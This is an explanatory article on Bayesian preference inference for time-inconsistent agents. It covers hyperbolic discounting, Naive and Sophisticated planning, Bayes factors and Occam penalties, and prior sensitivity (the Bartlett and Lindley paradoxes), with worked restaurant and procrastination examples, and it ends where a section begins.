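# How uniform priors on utilities and discount rates decide between explanations of an agent's behaviour in Bayesian inference

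## How does Bayesian inference work out what an agent wants from what it does?

Preference inference means working out what someone values from the choices they make. Economists and cognitive scientists study it, and recommender systems rely on it when they use a person's past clicks to choose what to display next. One standard approach is to model how an agent turns preferences into actions, then use the model to infer which preferences probably produced the actions observed. Cognitive scientists call this Bayesian inverse planning when the inference uses Bayes' rule, and in machine learning the wider family of methods is called inverse reinforcement learning. The inference is difficult because quite different agents can produce the same actions.

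Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) illustrate the problem with an example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Alice is looking for a place to eat on a small grid of streets that has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. She takes the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe, but it runs past D2, and she goes in and eats a donut. D1 was closer to where she started. Her walk was therefore inefficient whichever food she prefers, because she should have gone to D1 for a donut or kept walking to reach the cafe.

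Several explanations could account for Alice's behaviour. Perhaps she meant to eat at the cafe but gave in to temptation when she reached the donut store. Perhaps she often makes wrong turns, and this was one. She may have wanted a donut all along without knowing that D1 was open, or she may know both stores and like D2 better. These explanations imply different preferences. If she gave in to temptation, she values the cafe more than the donut she ate, but if she didn't know D1 was open, she wanted the donut. To choose between the explanations in a principled way, an observer needs a model in which each one is a possible setting of the parameters.

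### Utility and noisy choice

The model starts from a utility function U(s, a), a number for how much the agent values taking action a in state s, before any discounting for delay. For Alice a state is a position on the grid and an action is a step. The expected utility of a step adds whatever the agent expects to collect afterwards:

$$EU_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s'}[a']\big]$$

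Here s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The definition is recursive, so the value of each step depends on the value of the next, until the agent reaches a restaurant and the walk ends. The value also depends on what the agent assumes a′ will be, and that assumption can be wrong.

People don't reliably take the best action available to them, so the model makes choice noisy. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, a rule with the name softmax:

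$$C(a;s) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU_s[a]}$$

The agent chooses at random when α = 0 and approaches perfect maximisation as α goes to infinity, so a low α means noisy choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists this rule, which it calls Boltzmann rationality, among the most common behavioural models in the field.

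In an example from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans and Stuhlmüller with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, a diner chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal has utility −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant produces these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, so their expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3. At α = 1 the diner chooses the French restaurant about 89% of the time. At α = 0.1 that falls to 55%, and at α = 10 the diner almost never chooses the Italian one. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of α and the gap in expected utility, so multiplying every utility by ten and dividing α by ten leaves them unchanged.

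Softmax errors are random and get rarer as the stakes rise. This is a reasonable model of a badly thrown ball but a poor one of Fred, a smoker in the textbook. Fred smokes every day, though he knows all about the health effects and still wants to quit after several attempts. His behaviour is predictable, and nothing about it suggests that he acts at random in the rest of his life. An observer whose model contains only random error will therefore tend to conclude that Fred doesn't want to quit.

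### Hyperbolic discounting

Giving in at the door of a donut store looks more like Fred's kind of error. To capture it, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome at delay d from the present gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

The constant k is the discount rate, and k = 0 means no discounting.

With k = 1, an agent prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, because tomorrow's money has a weight of 1/2 and the 110 counts as 55. If both payments are thirty days further off, the agent would rather wait the extra day for the 110 dollars, because 100/31 is about 3.23 and 110/32 is about 3.44. Evans and colleagues describe the agent as switching back to the 100 dollars on the thirtieth day, but under the formula it switches earlier. The two offers are worth exactly 10 each nine days before the 100 dollars is due, and after that the agent prefers the 100 dollars.

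The preference flips because the curve is steep near the present and shallow further out, as Evans and colleagues stress in the slides for their conference talk. With k = 1, a day's wait halves the value of something available today, but an extra day takes only about 3% off the value of something thirty days away. Exponential discounting, where the weight is γ to the power d for some constant γ, takes off the same fraction for every day of waiting, so the agent's preference between two payments a day apart doesn't change as they get closer. Skalse and Abate cite a proof, going back to Strotz in 1955, that only exponential discounting has this consistency.

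### Naive and Sophisticated planning

Two agents with the same discount curve can differ in whether they foresee that their preferences will flip. A Naive agent wrongly expects its future self to keep its present ranking of the options, while a Sophisticated agent correctly predicts that its future self will be tempted and plans around the temptation.

Skalse and Abate have a neat minimal case. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that is worth 30, with k = 1. Seen from the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home at 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, though, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home wins. The Naive agent therefore buys the membership and never uses it. The Sophisticated agent works out that it wouldn't exercise, and doesn't buy.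 (Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" agent, which sticks to its original plan and does exercise. Evans and colleagues have no such type in their model.)

In the equations the two types differ by a single term. Expected utility now carries a delay d, which counts how many steps into the future the agent is looking:

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

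When the agent moves, d is 0. When a Naive agent imagines its next move, it draws a′ from C(s′, d+1), as if its future self would still measure delays from the time of planning. A Sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0), which is how it will choose when it reaches s′.

Alice's path is what this produces for a Naive agent. The textbook has a street map with the same set of restaurants, on which the nearer donut store is 4 steps from the start, the farther one 5, and the cafe 7 by a short route past the farther donut store or 9 by a detour that avoids it. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two utilities, one that the agent receives on arrival and one that follows a step later, so that an option can be tempting up close. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while the vegetarian meal is worth −10 on arrival and 20 a step later. Without discounting the meal wins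 by 10 to 0. With k = 1, and ignoring any cost of walking, the values come out like this:

| Destination | Value seen from the start | Value seen from the corner beside D2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 0.33 | |
| D2 | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Cafe, short route | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| Cafe, detour | 0.82 | |

A Naive agent takes the short route to the cafe because it looks best from the start. It keeps looking best until the corner beside D2, where the donut is one step away and the cafe is three. There Alice prefers the donut and turns left.

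Beth, a Sophisticated agent with the same preferences, knows that the short route really ends at D2, so it is worth only 0.24 to her. She takes the detour, which is worth 0.82, and gets her vegetarian meal. If the detour were closed, her best option would be to go straight to D1, which matches what Evans and colleagues say about her. They also describe a Beth who values the cafe so highly that she correctly predicts she'll walk past the donuts.

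The discount rate matters as much as the type. At k = 0.5, the same utilities give 2.67 for the cafe and 1.67 for the donut at the corner, so Alice walks on. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulations of a hyperbolic discounter on a grid. The time-inconsistent path appeared at discount rates of 2.0 and above, and the consistent path at 0.5 and below.

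### From one agent to a space of agents

To allow for explanations based on ignorance, Evans and colleagues give the agent a belief p(s), a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and it plans by averaging expected utility over the possibilities. In the paper, Alice counts as not knowing that D1 is open if she gives it a probability below 0.15. A false belief also offers a rival explanation of Beth's detour. If the Noodle Shop is closed but she gives a probability above 0.85 to its being open, she may have been heading there and settled for the cafe. Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, already has a chapter on models for agents with false beliefs and time inconsistency.

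One fully specified agent is now a tuple:

$$\theta = (p(s),\, U,\, Y,\, k,\, \alpha)$$

That is, its beliefs, its utilities, its type Y (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), its discount rate and its noise parameter. The observer doesn't know θ. What the observer has is a sequence of actions, from time 0 to time T, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

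On the right, P(θ) is the prior, the probability of that agent before the observer has seen it do anything. The other factor is the likelihood, the probability that this agent would take these actions. The left side is the posterior, the probability of the agent given the observed actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate agent, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

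The likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities of the actions at each step. Alice's turn at the corner can be treated as a choice between donut and cafe if we ignore any errors later in the walk. The Naive agent in the table, with α = 10, chooses the donut with a probability of about 0.84. An agent with the same utilities and α but no discounting values the cafe at 10 more than the donut, so its probability of choosing the donut is around e^−100, which is effectively zero. Lowering that agent's α to 0.1 raises the probability to 27%. But an agent that noisy was also liable to leave the route at each of the four earlier steps, and the likelihood includes the probability that it didn't.

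Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors on bounded intervals for every component of θ. "Uniform" means that all values in the interval start out equally probable, and "independent" means that an observer who learned an agent's discount rate, for example, would learn nothing about how much it likes donuts. The paper's plots of the posterior give an idea of the scale. One runs from 0 to 10 for the utilities of the donut store and the cafe, and another covers discount rates from 0 to 2.

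A program in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models, computes the posterior on a grid. Each continuous quantity gets a finite set of values, and the program multiplies prior by likelihood for every combination of values, each of which describes a possible agent. Dynamic programming keeps this manageable by storing the value of a position that many routes share instead of recomputing it. Since the prior is flat, any two agents on an evenly spaced grid have the same prior probability, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities is the ratio of their likelihoods.

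### Two things that "prior" can mean

So far the observer has compared single agents, each with an exact value for every parameter. Stories about Alice such as "she gave in to temptation" are broader, because this one covers every Naive agent, whatever its discount rate and utilities. An explanation in this sense is a family of agents that share a feature but differ in their parameter values. The word "prior" becomes ambiguous once the observer compares families.

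"Prior" can mean the probability of an explanation as a whole, such as the probability that Alice is a Naive discounter before we watch her walk anywhere. It can also mean how probability is spread over the parameter values within an explanation, such as how likely it is, if Alice is Naive, that k is near 1 and that she values the cafe a little more than the donut. An observer can change either one without changing the other. For example, widening the range for both utilities from 0–10 to 0–20 doesn't change the probability that Alice is Naive, but it cuts the prior density at any pair of utilities in the original range to a quarter. Both matter for comparing explanations. The spread matters because it determines the marginal likelihood, which is the average of the likelihood over an explanation's parameter values.

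In the restaurant model the type Y is a separate variable, so an observer can set the probability of "Naive" directly. Other explanations have no variable of their own, and their prior probabilities follow from how the priors on beliefs and utilities are spread. If the prior on Alice's belief that D1 is open were flat from 0 to 1, the explanation "she doesn't know that D1 is open" would start at 0.15, because any belief below 0.15 counts as not knowing. "She prefers D2 to D1" would start at one half if the two stores' utilities had the same flat prior. Neither number need reflect anyone's opinion about how often people overlook shops or have favourite branches.

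Calling a prior "uniform" is still ambiguous, because it can be uniform over discount rates or over models. In one example, the textbook gives equal probability to discount rates of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Only a rate of 0 means no discounting, so the prior probability that the agent doesn't discount is 0.2. The same example compares this model with a simpler one in which the agent never discounts, and mentions putting a uniform prior on the two models. The simpler model then gets half the probability and the five rates share the other half equally, so the prior probability that the agent doesn't discount becomes 0.6.

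## Why can an explanation that fits the behaviour well still lose?

The marginal likelihood averages over every agent an explanation covers, and most of the agents covered by "she gave in to temptation" wouldn't have taken Alice's walk. For an explanation M, with θ now standing for the parameters that vary within it and D for the observed actions, the average is

$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\,P(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta$$

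Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that the observer integrates over the parameters instead of maximising over them. A parameter setting that fits the actions very well raises the average likelihood only in proportion to its prior probability. They also point out that the integral is the probability the observer would have assigned to these actions before seeing any of them.

The ratio of two explanations' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and it converts the odds before the observation into the odds afterwards:

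$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)}$$

### Five choices

As a toy example, suppose an agent makes five choices on a walk, each between two options. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which gives the observed actions a probability of 0.9 in 2% of its space of utilities and discount rates, and about 0 everywhere else. The other explanation is noise, meaning the agent flips a fair coin at every choice.

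The marginal likelihood of discounting is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and that of noise is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.031. If the observer starts with equal confidence in the two, noise ends up about 1.7 times as probable as discounting, even though the walk is 29 times as probable under the best-fitting discounters as under noise.

A lead of 1.7 to 1 isn't much. On Kass and Raftery's rough scale, a Bayes factor below 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, and one between 20 and 150 is strong. But an observer who looked only at the best fit would have concluded that the evidence strongly favoured discounting.

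### Best fit times Occam factor

The physicist David MacKay gave the standard account of what happened here in a chapter of his textbook on information theory. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, starts from the fact that the product inside the integral often has one sharp peak, at the best-fitting setting θ*. The area under a peak is roughly its height times its width. The height is the likelihood at θ* times the prior density there. Call the width σ_{θ|D}, since it is the range of θ that remains plausible once the data are in. If the prior is uniform over an interval of width σ_θ, its density is 1/σ_θ everywhere in the interval, and so

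$$P(D \mid M) \approx \underbrace{P(D \mid \theta^*, M)}_{\text{best fit}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{\theta \mid D}}{\sigma_\theta}}_{\text{Occam factor}}$$

The name comes from Occam's razor, the advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits. With several parameters the widths become volumes, and the Occam factor is the share of the explanation's prior that lies in its fitting region, the set of settings that make the observed actions probable. For discounting in the example it is 0.02. The coin-flipper behaves the same way whatever its utilities are, so nothing in its parameter space fits worse than anything else and its Occam factor is 1. (In the full restaurant model the noise parameter α has a range of its own, and only the low end of it produces anything like coin-flipping, so noise has an Occam factor below 1 there too.)

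MacKay suggests treating an explanation as a collection of mutually exclusive sub-explanations, only one of which is consistent with the data. The Occam factor is then one over the number of sub-explanations. Discounting can be treated as fifty sub-explanations, each making a different claim about the agent's utilities and discount rate. Only one of them is consistent with the walk, so discounting has an Occam factor of 1/50.

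Putting the approximation into the odds formula splits the verdict into three terms:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{ratio of best fits} \times \text{ratio of Occam factors}$$

For discounting against noise, this comes to 1 × 28.8 × 0.02, or 0.58, which is the same odds of 1.7 to 1 in favour of noise. The prior probability of an explanation as a whole affects only the first term, while the spread of prior probability over its parameter values affects the third. An observer who thought giving in to temptation twice as common as wandering at random would double the first term, which would put discounting slightly ahead. Neither kind of prior changes the ratio of best fits, unless the range of parameter values is too narrow to include the best-fitting setting.

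### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

MacKay points out that the Bayes factor already includes a preference for simple explanations, so observers don't need to add one to the prior odds, although they can. This preference arises because the probabilities an explanation assigns to all the things the agent might have done must add up to 1. Giving more probability to one behaviour therefore leaves less for the others.

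Five two-way choices allow 32 different sequences. The discounting explanation covers agents who like donuts so much that they go straight to the nearest store, agents who like vegetables so much that the donuts never tempt them, and agents who barely discount. Because its probability is spread over all these agents, it gives the observed sequence only 0.018 and the other 31 sequences a total of 0.982. Coin-flipping gives every sequence 1/32, or about 0.031, so it makes the observed sequence more probable than the discounting explanation does.

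"Simple" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the explanation that wins. The coin-flipper wins even though it spreads its predictions as thinly as possible, whereas in MacKay's usual picture the simple model concentrates its predictions and the complex one spreads them thinly. Discounting loses because most of its settings gave high probability to some other walk. Counting parameters isn't enough to measure complexity either. In *Measuring model complexity with the prior predictive*, the psychologist Wolf Vanpaemel proposes a measure that also accounts for the model's form, the range of its parameters and their prior. He criticises earlier measures for leaving out the prior.

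The penalty matches an ordinary suspicion of coincidences. In another of MacKay's examples, a picture shows a tree with a box sticking out on both sides of the trunk. There could be one box behind the tree, or two that happen to have the same height and colour. With 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colours, the two-box theory loses a factor of 20 for the matching heights, a factor of 16 for the matching colours, and a factor of about 2 for each box because it happens to have an edge hidden behind the trunk. Together, these factors favour one box by roughly 1000 to 1.

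Alice gives in to temptation only if she values the cafe enough to set out for it, but not so much that she walks past the donuts. Evans and colleagues say this is why their Naive and Sophisticated explanations, which "require a narrow range of utility values", score lower than explanations based on false beliefs or a preference for one branch.

### The second episode

If the agent takes the same walk again, settings in the fitting region give both walks together a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the marginal likelihood of discounting is 0.02 × 0.81 = 0.0162. The coin has to come up right ten times, which has a probability of about 0.00098. The evidence now favours discounting by about 17 to 1.

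After the first walk, nearly all the probability within the discounting explanation sits in the fitting region, so the explanation predicts the second walk with a probability of 0.9. The noise explanation has no parameters to update, so it still predicts the second walk with a probability of 1/32. The second walk on its own therefore favours discounting by 28.8 to 1, which easily outweighs the earlier 1.7 to 1 in favour of noise.

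So the Occam penalty applies once, while the noise penalty applies at every choice. MacKay's chapter also expresses this in terms of message lengths, where an event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to communicate. Describing the agent as a discounter takes 5.6 bits to specify which of the fifty kinds it is, then 0.15 bits for each walk. Describing it as a coin-flipper takes no bits for the agent and 5 bits for each walk. After one walk, the discounter description totals 5.8 bits and the coin-flipper description 5. After two, the totals are 5.9 and 10.

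The calculation depends on using the posterior from the first walk as the prior for the second. Psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers shows what goes wrong otherwise in *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, on Bayesian Spectacles. In an imaginary trial, one patient in each of ten pairs gets a chiropractic treatment for neck pain and the other gets a sham. One hypothesis is that the two patients in a pair are equally likely to do better. The other puts a uniform prior on the treatment's success rate.

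Suppose the treatment wins in the first five pairs and the sham wins in the next five. The first five results favour the uniform prior over an even chance by 5.33 to 1. An observer who started afresh from the uniform prior would get 5.33 to 1 again from the next five, although the ten results split evenly. An observer who carries the posterior forward expects more wins for the treatment, so the sham's five wins favour an even chance by 14.44 to 1. The overall result is then 2.71 to 1 for an even chance, the same as if all ten pairs had arrived together.

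Starting again from the uniform priors for the second walk would give discounting 0.018 × 0.018, or 0.00032, and noise would win by 3 to 1. That result would be wrong unless the agent had new utilities and a new discount rate on each walk. Applying the penalty once assumes that the agent stays the same. Discounting also benefits because the second walk was identical to the first. If the second walk were on another map, and only half of the original fitting region predicted it, the Occam factor would fall from 0.02 to 0.01 and discounting would lead by about 8 to 1.

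### Widening the range

If the observer of the single walk makes the uniform range of one parameter ten times as wide, and none of the new settings predicts the walk, the fitting region stays the same size but holds 0.2% of the prior instead of 2%. The marginal likelihood therefore drops from 0.018 to 0.0018, even though the best fit is still 0.9. The noise explanation led by 1.7 to 1 and now leads by 17 to 1, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Widening the ranges of two parameters in this way would divide the marginal likelihood by a hundred.

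The division by ten is exact only if the additional range contains no settings that fit. This assumption is reasonable for discount rates but less so for utilities. A discounter with little noise chooses its route mostly by the ratio between the utilities, so if the ranges for donut and cafe grow together, the region of settings that fit can grow too. The effect of changing the scale depends on the form of the prior as well as its width.

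Statisticians know the general result as Bartlett's paradox, after a comment that M. S. Bartlett published in 1957. The textbook setting compares a null hypothesis, that some quantity θ has one exact value, with an alternative on which θ could have any value. The observer sees one noisy measurement x, in units of its own standard deviation from the null value. Give θ a bell-shaped prior under the alternative, centred on the null value, with a variance n times that of the measurement. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, has the Bayes factor in favour of the null as

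$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1+n}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,x^2}{2(1+n)}\right)$$

The exponential reflects how badly the null fits, and it levels off as n grows. The square root is the Occam penalty on the alternative, and it grows without limit. For a measurement three standard deviations from the null, which most people would take as decent evidence that the null is false, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of the prior, relative to the measurement's | Bayes factor |
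| --- | --- |
| 3 | 18 to 1 against the null |
| 10 | 8.6 to 1 against the null |
| 100 | 1.1 to 1 for the null |
| 1,000 | 11 to 1 for the null |

For any measurement, a wide enough prior makes the null hypothesis win. But *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that for any fixed width, an extreme enough measurement makes the alternative win. "No discounting" is a null hypothesis of this kind because it sets k to exactly 0, while the alternative lets k vary.

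Lindley's paradox, from the same year, leads to a similar conclusion by a different argument. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, puts half the prior probability on the null value and spreads the rest uniformly over an interval. He then imagines larger and larger samples whose average is always just far enough from the null to be significant at the 5% level, the conventional threshold for rejecting it. With 10 observations, the probability of the null falls from 0.5 to 0.16. With 300 it is back to 0.50, and with 10,000 it is 0.85, so a result that would lead a conventional test to reject the null is now good evidence for it.

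The Occam factor explains both paradoxes. In Lindley's case, the best-fitting alternative always fits 6.8 times as well as the null because the significance level is fixed. But the width of the fitting region is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size and the prior range is fixed, so the Occam factor shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. In Bartlett's case, the Occam factor shrinks because the prior range grows while the fitting region stays the same.

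Authors disagree about whether the effects of sample size and of the prior's width are one paradox. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) uses both Lindley's and Bartlett's names for the effect of diffuse priors, and Robert calls the two readings mathematically equivalent. *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (2025) argues that Lindley was concerned only with sample size, and treats the effect of the prior's width separately, as "Bartlett's Anomaly". The distinction matters to anyone worried that more data will mislead them. As Robert points out, results don't normally stay on the edge of significance as a sample grows. If the null is false, the evidence against it grows without limit, and the Bayes factor increasingly favours the alternative.

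### Why an unbounded range gives no answer

If the discount rate has no upper limit, a uniform prior on it has an infinite total for any constant density c above zero. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Since no value of c makes the total equal 1, the choice of c is arbitrary.

With this prior, the integral for discounting is c times the area under the likelihood curve. If that area is finite, as it is when only a limited range of k fits, the Bayes factor for discounting over noise is proportional to c, so the observer can get any answer by choosing c. Using wider and wider proper priors doesn't help, because by Bartlett's argument the Bayes factor goes to zero and discounting loses whatever the agent does. MacKay concludes that with improper priors the marginal likelihoods and Occam factors are "meaningless".

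The exception is a parameter that appears in both explanations, because the same constant c is then in both the numerator and the denominator of the Bayes factor and cancels. Harold Jeffreys, who developed Bayes factors in the 1930s, used improper priors this way for quantities such as the unknown spread of the measurements. Kass and Raftery report that the prior on a common parameter matters little when its estimate is nearly uncorrelated with that of the parameter under test. Utilities appear in both the discounting and the noise explanations, but they don't meet that condition, because discounting fits the behaviour only if the utilities lie in a narrow band, while coin-flipping fits equally well whatever they are.

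None of this trouble arises when the observer has settled on an explanation and only wants to know its parameters. Suppose the agent is certainly a discounter, and the question is how large k is. With a uniform prior of width R, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(k \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid k)\cdot \frac{1}{R}}{\int P(D \mid k')\cdot \frac{1}{R}\,dk'}$$

The 1/R cancels, so making the range ten times as wide leaves the posterior for k unchanged, provided the original range already contained all the values that fit. Even an improper prior can work, since c cancels in the same way. The range does matter if the likelihood is still high at its edge, which can easily happen when the data are a single walk. Kass and Raftery note that people often choose priors for convenience in estimation, because the choice has little effect when the sample is fairly large, but they warn that this isn't true of testing. So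 if a researcher finds that the inferred utilities barely change when the ranges change, they have learned very little about whether the comparison between explanations would change.

### Is the penalty an artefact of arbitrary ranges?

A sceptic can fairly complain that the verdict depends on the width of a prior that nobody thought hard about. Shafer (1982) describes this problem in discussing Lindley's paradox. The data point to a small interval of parameter values, but a diffuse prior gives that interval little probability. That low probability presumably reflects earlier evidence against the interval, yet often there was none. For example, someone may let utilities run from 0 to 10 only because the grid had to stop somewhere. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) calls it a common fallacy to suppose that a diffuse prior represents a lack of knowledge, and holds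 that Bartlett's result looks paradoxical only to people who accept the fallacy.

Default scales don't remove the problem. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* examines four kinds of Bayes factor with their recommended defaults and finds that the result is usually biased for or against the null.

The best reply is that a parameter's range is part of the theory. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing: An apologia for the Bayes factor* (2010) argues that parameters in psychological models correspond to psychological variables, and that there is often theory about which values those variables can take. The prior expresses that theory, so a method for comparing models should be sensitive to the prior.

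For example, a uniform prior on the discount rate k from 0 to 2 assumes that nobody values a donut one step away at less than a third of a donut in the hand. A prior from 0 to 20 allows for agents who value it at less than 5%. The wider prior makes the theory of temptation vaguer, so it seems right that the theory gets less credit when k turns out to be near 1. Robert makes the same argument about the extreme case, saying that an observer who is completely undecided about what the alternative predicts should not choose it.

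This reply works well for discount rates, because people can use evidence from other choices to argue about which rates are plausible. It is weaker for utilities, which affect behaviour only through their product with α, so we can't tell which agents a range of 0 to 10 treats as plausible without also knowing the range of α.

Some statisticians have tried to remove the dependence on ranges. One method, which Kass and Raftery describe, uses part of the data to train the prior and computes the Bayes factor from the rest. If the first walk is the training data, the second favours discounting by 28.8 to 1, and this would be the same if the original range were ten times as wide. But the observer then ignores how poorly discounting predicted the first walk. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) describes another method, which Robert proposed in 1993. It raises the prior odds of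 an explanation as its parameter prior gets more diffuse, to offset the fall in its Bayes factor. Wagenmakers is unimpressed by such attempts. In the Bayesian Spectacles post he argues that sensitivity to the prior makes the answer the same whether data arrive together or in batches, and he speculates that any other method is either equivalent to the Bayes factor or inconsistent with itself.

Any proper prior that puts only part of its probability in the fitting region produces a penalty, so the penalty isn't an artefact. Its size does depend on the prior's range, and whether that matters depends on how closely matched the explanations are. It hardly matters in one of MacKay's examples. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits the rule "add 4", but it also fits a certain cubic formula perfectly. With whole numbers from −50 to 50 for the step, the starting number and the numerators of the cubic's fractions,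 and from 1 to 50 for the denominators, adding is favoured by about forty million to one. If the range for the step were ten times as wide, adding would still be favoured by about four million to one.

The verdict from a single walk is much more fragile. Discounting beats noise once its fitting region holds more than 3.5% of the prior, so nearly halving the range of one parameter, without cutting into the fitting region, would reverse the verdict. After two walks the threshold is 0.12%, and the range would have to be about 17 times as wide for the two explanations to tie. Kass and Raftery recommend halving and doubling the spread of the prior and recomputing the Bayes factor, and *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* extends this by plotting the Bayes factor across a range of prior settings. If a researcher also reports the threshold,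 readers with other views about which agents are plausible can work out their own verdict.

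## Who wins when the agent is a procrastinator?

In the five-choice example, we assumed that discounting fitted the walk in 2% of its prior. For a real model, we have to calculate that share from the equations. The textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* has a case small enough to do by hand, in which an agent has a task with a deadline and puts it off day after day until the last possible moment, then does it.

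Someone watching might think that the agent discounts the future, or that it chooses almost at random and happened to leave the work until the end. Until the last day, they might also think that the agent doesn't care about the task and will never do it.

### The task

Each day the agent either waits or works. Working costs 1 immediately, and the reward R arrives a day later. Every day of waiting takes 0.1 off the reward, so an agent that works after n waits collects R − 0.1n. There are nine chances to work, and the tenth day is for collecting the reward. In the data, the agent waits eight times and then works at the ninth and last chance. (The prose of the textbook has the agent missing a good option nine times out of ten, but the coded data contain eight waits.)

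Without discounting, working after n waits is worth R − 1 − 0.1n, which falls every day the agent waits. An agent that neither discounts nor makes mistakes therefore works on the first day if R is above 1 and never works otherwise, so no value of R makes it leave the work until the deadline.

A Naive discounter can do exactly that. Suppose k = 4 and R = 7. On the first day, working at once is worth −1 + 7/5 = 0.40 to the agent, and working tomorrow is worth −1/5 + 6.9/9 = 0.57. It waits, fully expecting to work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, it faces nearly the same comparison:

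| Waits so far | Value of working now | Value of working tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.24 | no chance left |

The agent works at the last chance because otherwise it would get nothing. Ignoring discounting, it ends up with 6.2 − 1 = 5.2, when it could have had 6 by working on the first day.

A Sophisticated agent with the same k and R would work on the third day. It reasons backwards from the deadline and sees that if it waits on the third day, it won't do the work for another three days. It values that outcome at 0.31 and working immediately at 0.36. Foresight shortens this agent's delay but doesn't eliminate it. The code for this example includes only Naive discounters, so the analysis below leaves out the Sophisticated type.

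### What the observer has to infer

The observer knows that work costs 1 and that each wait costs 0.1. The unknowns are the reward, the discount rate and the noise parameter, and the textbook gives them these independent priors:

| Parameter | Possible values | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward R | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | equal |
| Discount rate k | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | equal |
| Noise parameter α | 0.1, 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |

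The Optimal model fixes k at 0, while the Possibly Discounting model lets k take any of the five values. The name "Optimal" is slightly odd, because the model also covers agents with α = 0.1, who choose almost at random. The Optimal model includes both the explanation that the agent's choices are noisy and the explanation that the agent doesn't care.

Only one of the five discount rates is 0, so an observer who uses the Possibly Discounting model starts out 80% sure that the agent discounts. With nine non-zero rates instead of four, the observer would start out 90% sure, even if all the new rates lay between 0 and 4.

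### Which discounters wait and then work?

At α = 100 or α = 1000 the agent hardly ever makes a mistake, so we need to find the pairs of k and R for which the agent judges each of its eight waits, and then working, to be the best choice. Two conditions determine which pairs these are.

At the last chance, the reward has shrunk to R − 0.8 and is a day away. The agent works if

$$-1 + \frac{R-0.8}{1+k} > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad R > 1.8 + k$$

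On the first day, the agent waits if working tomorrow looks better than working now:

$$-\frac{1}{1+k} + \frac{R-0.1}{1+2k} > -1 + \frac{R}{1+k}$$

Multiplying both sides by (1 + k)(1 + 2k) and collecting terms gives k(1 + 2k) > kR + 0.1(1 + k). Dividing by k then gives

$$R < 0.9 + 2k - \frac{0.1}{k}$$

The other days add no further conditions. Postponing is hardest to justify on the first day, when the reward is largest, so an agent that waits then will wait again every day until the last chance. If postponing by one day looks worse than working now, so does postponing for longer.

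The reward must be big enough to be worth a day's wait at the deadline but small enough that the agent puts the work off at the start. Both conditions can hold only if 1.8 + k is less than 0.9 + 2k − 0.1/k, which simplifies to (k − 1)(k + 0.1) > 0. So no reward fits the agent's behaviour unless k is above 1.

| k | R must exceed | R must be below | Rewards on the grid that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
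| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | none |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | none |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.85 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8.875 | 6, 7, 8 |

Of the 32 pairs of a non-zero k and a reward R, four fit, or 12.5%. This share is close to the one for continuous priors, though a coarse grid can easily give a misleading share. If k were uniform between 0 and 4 and R between 0 and 8, the fitting region would hold 14% of the prior.

### Discounting against noise

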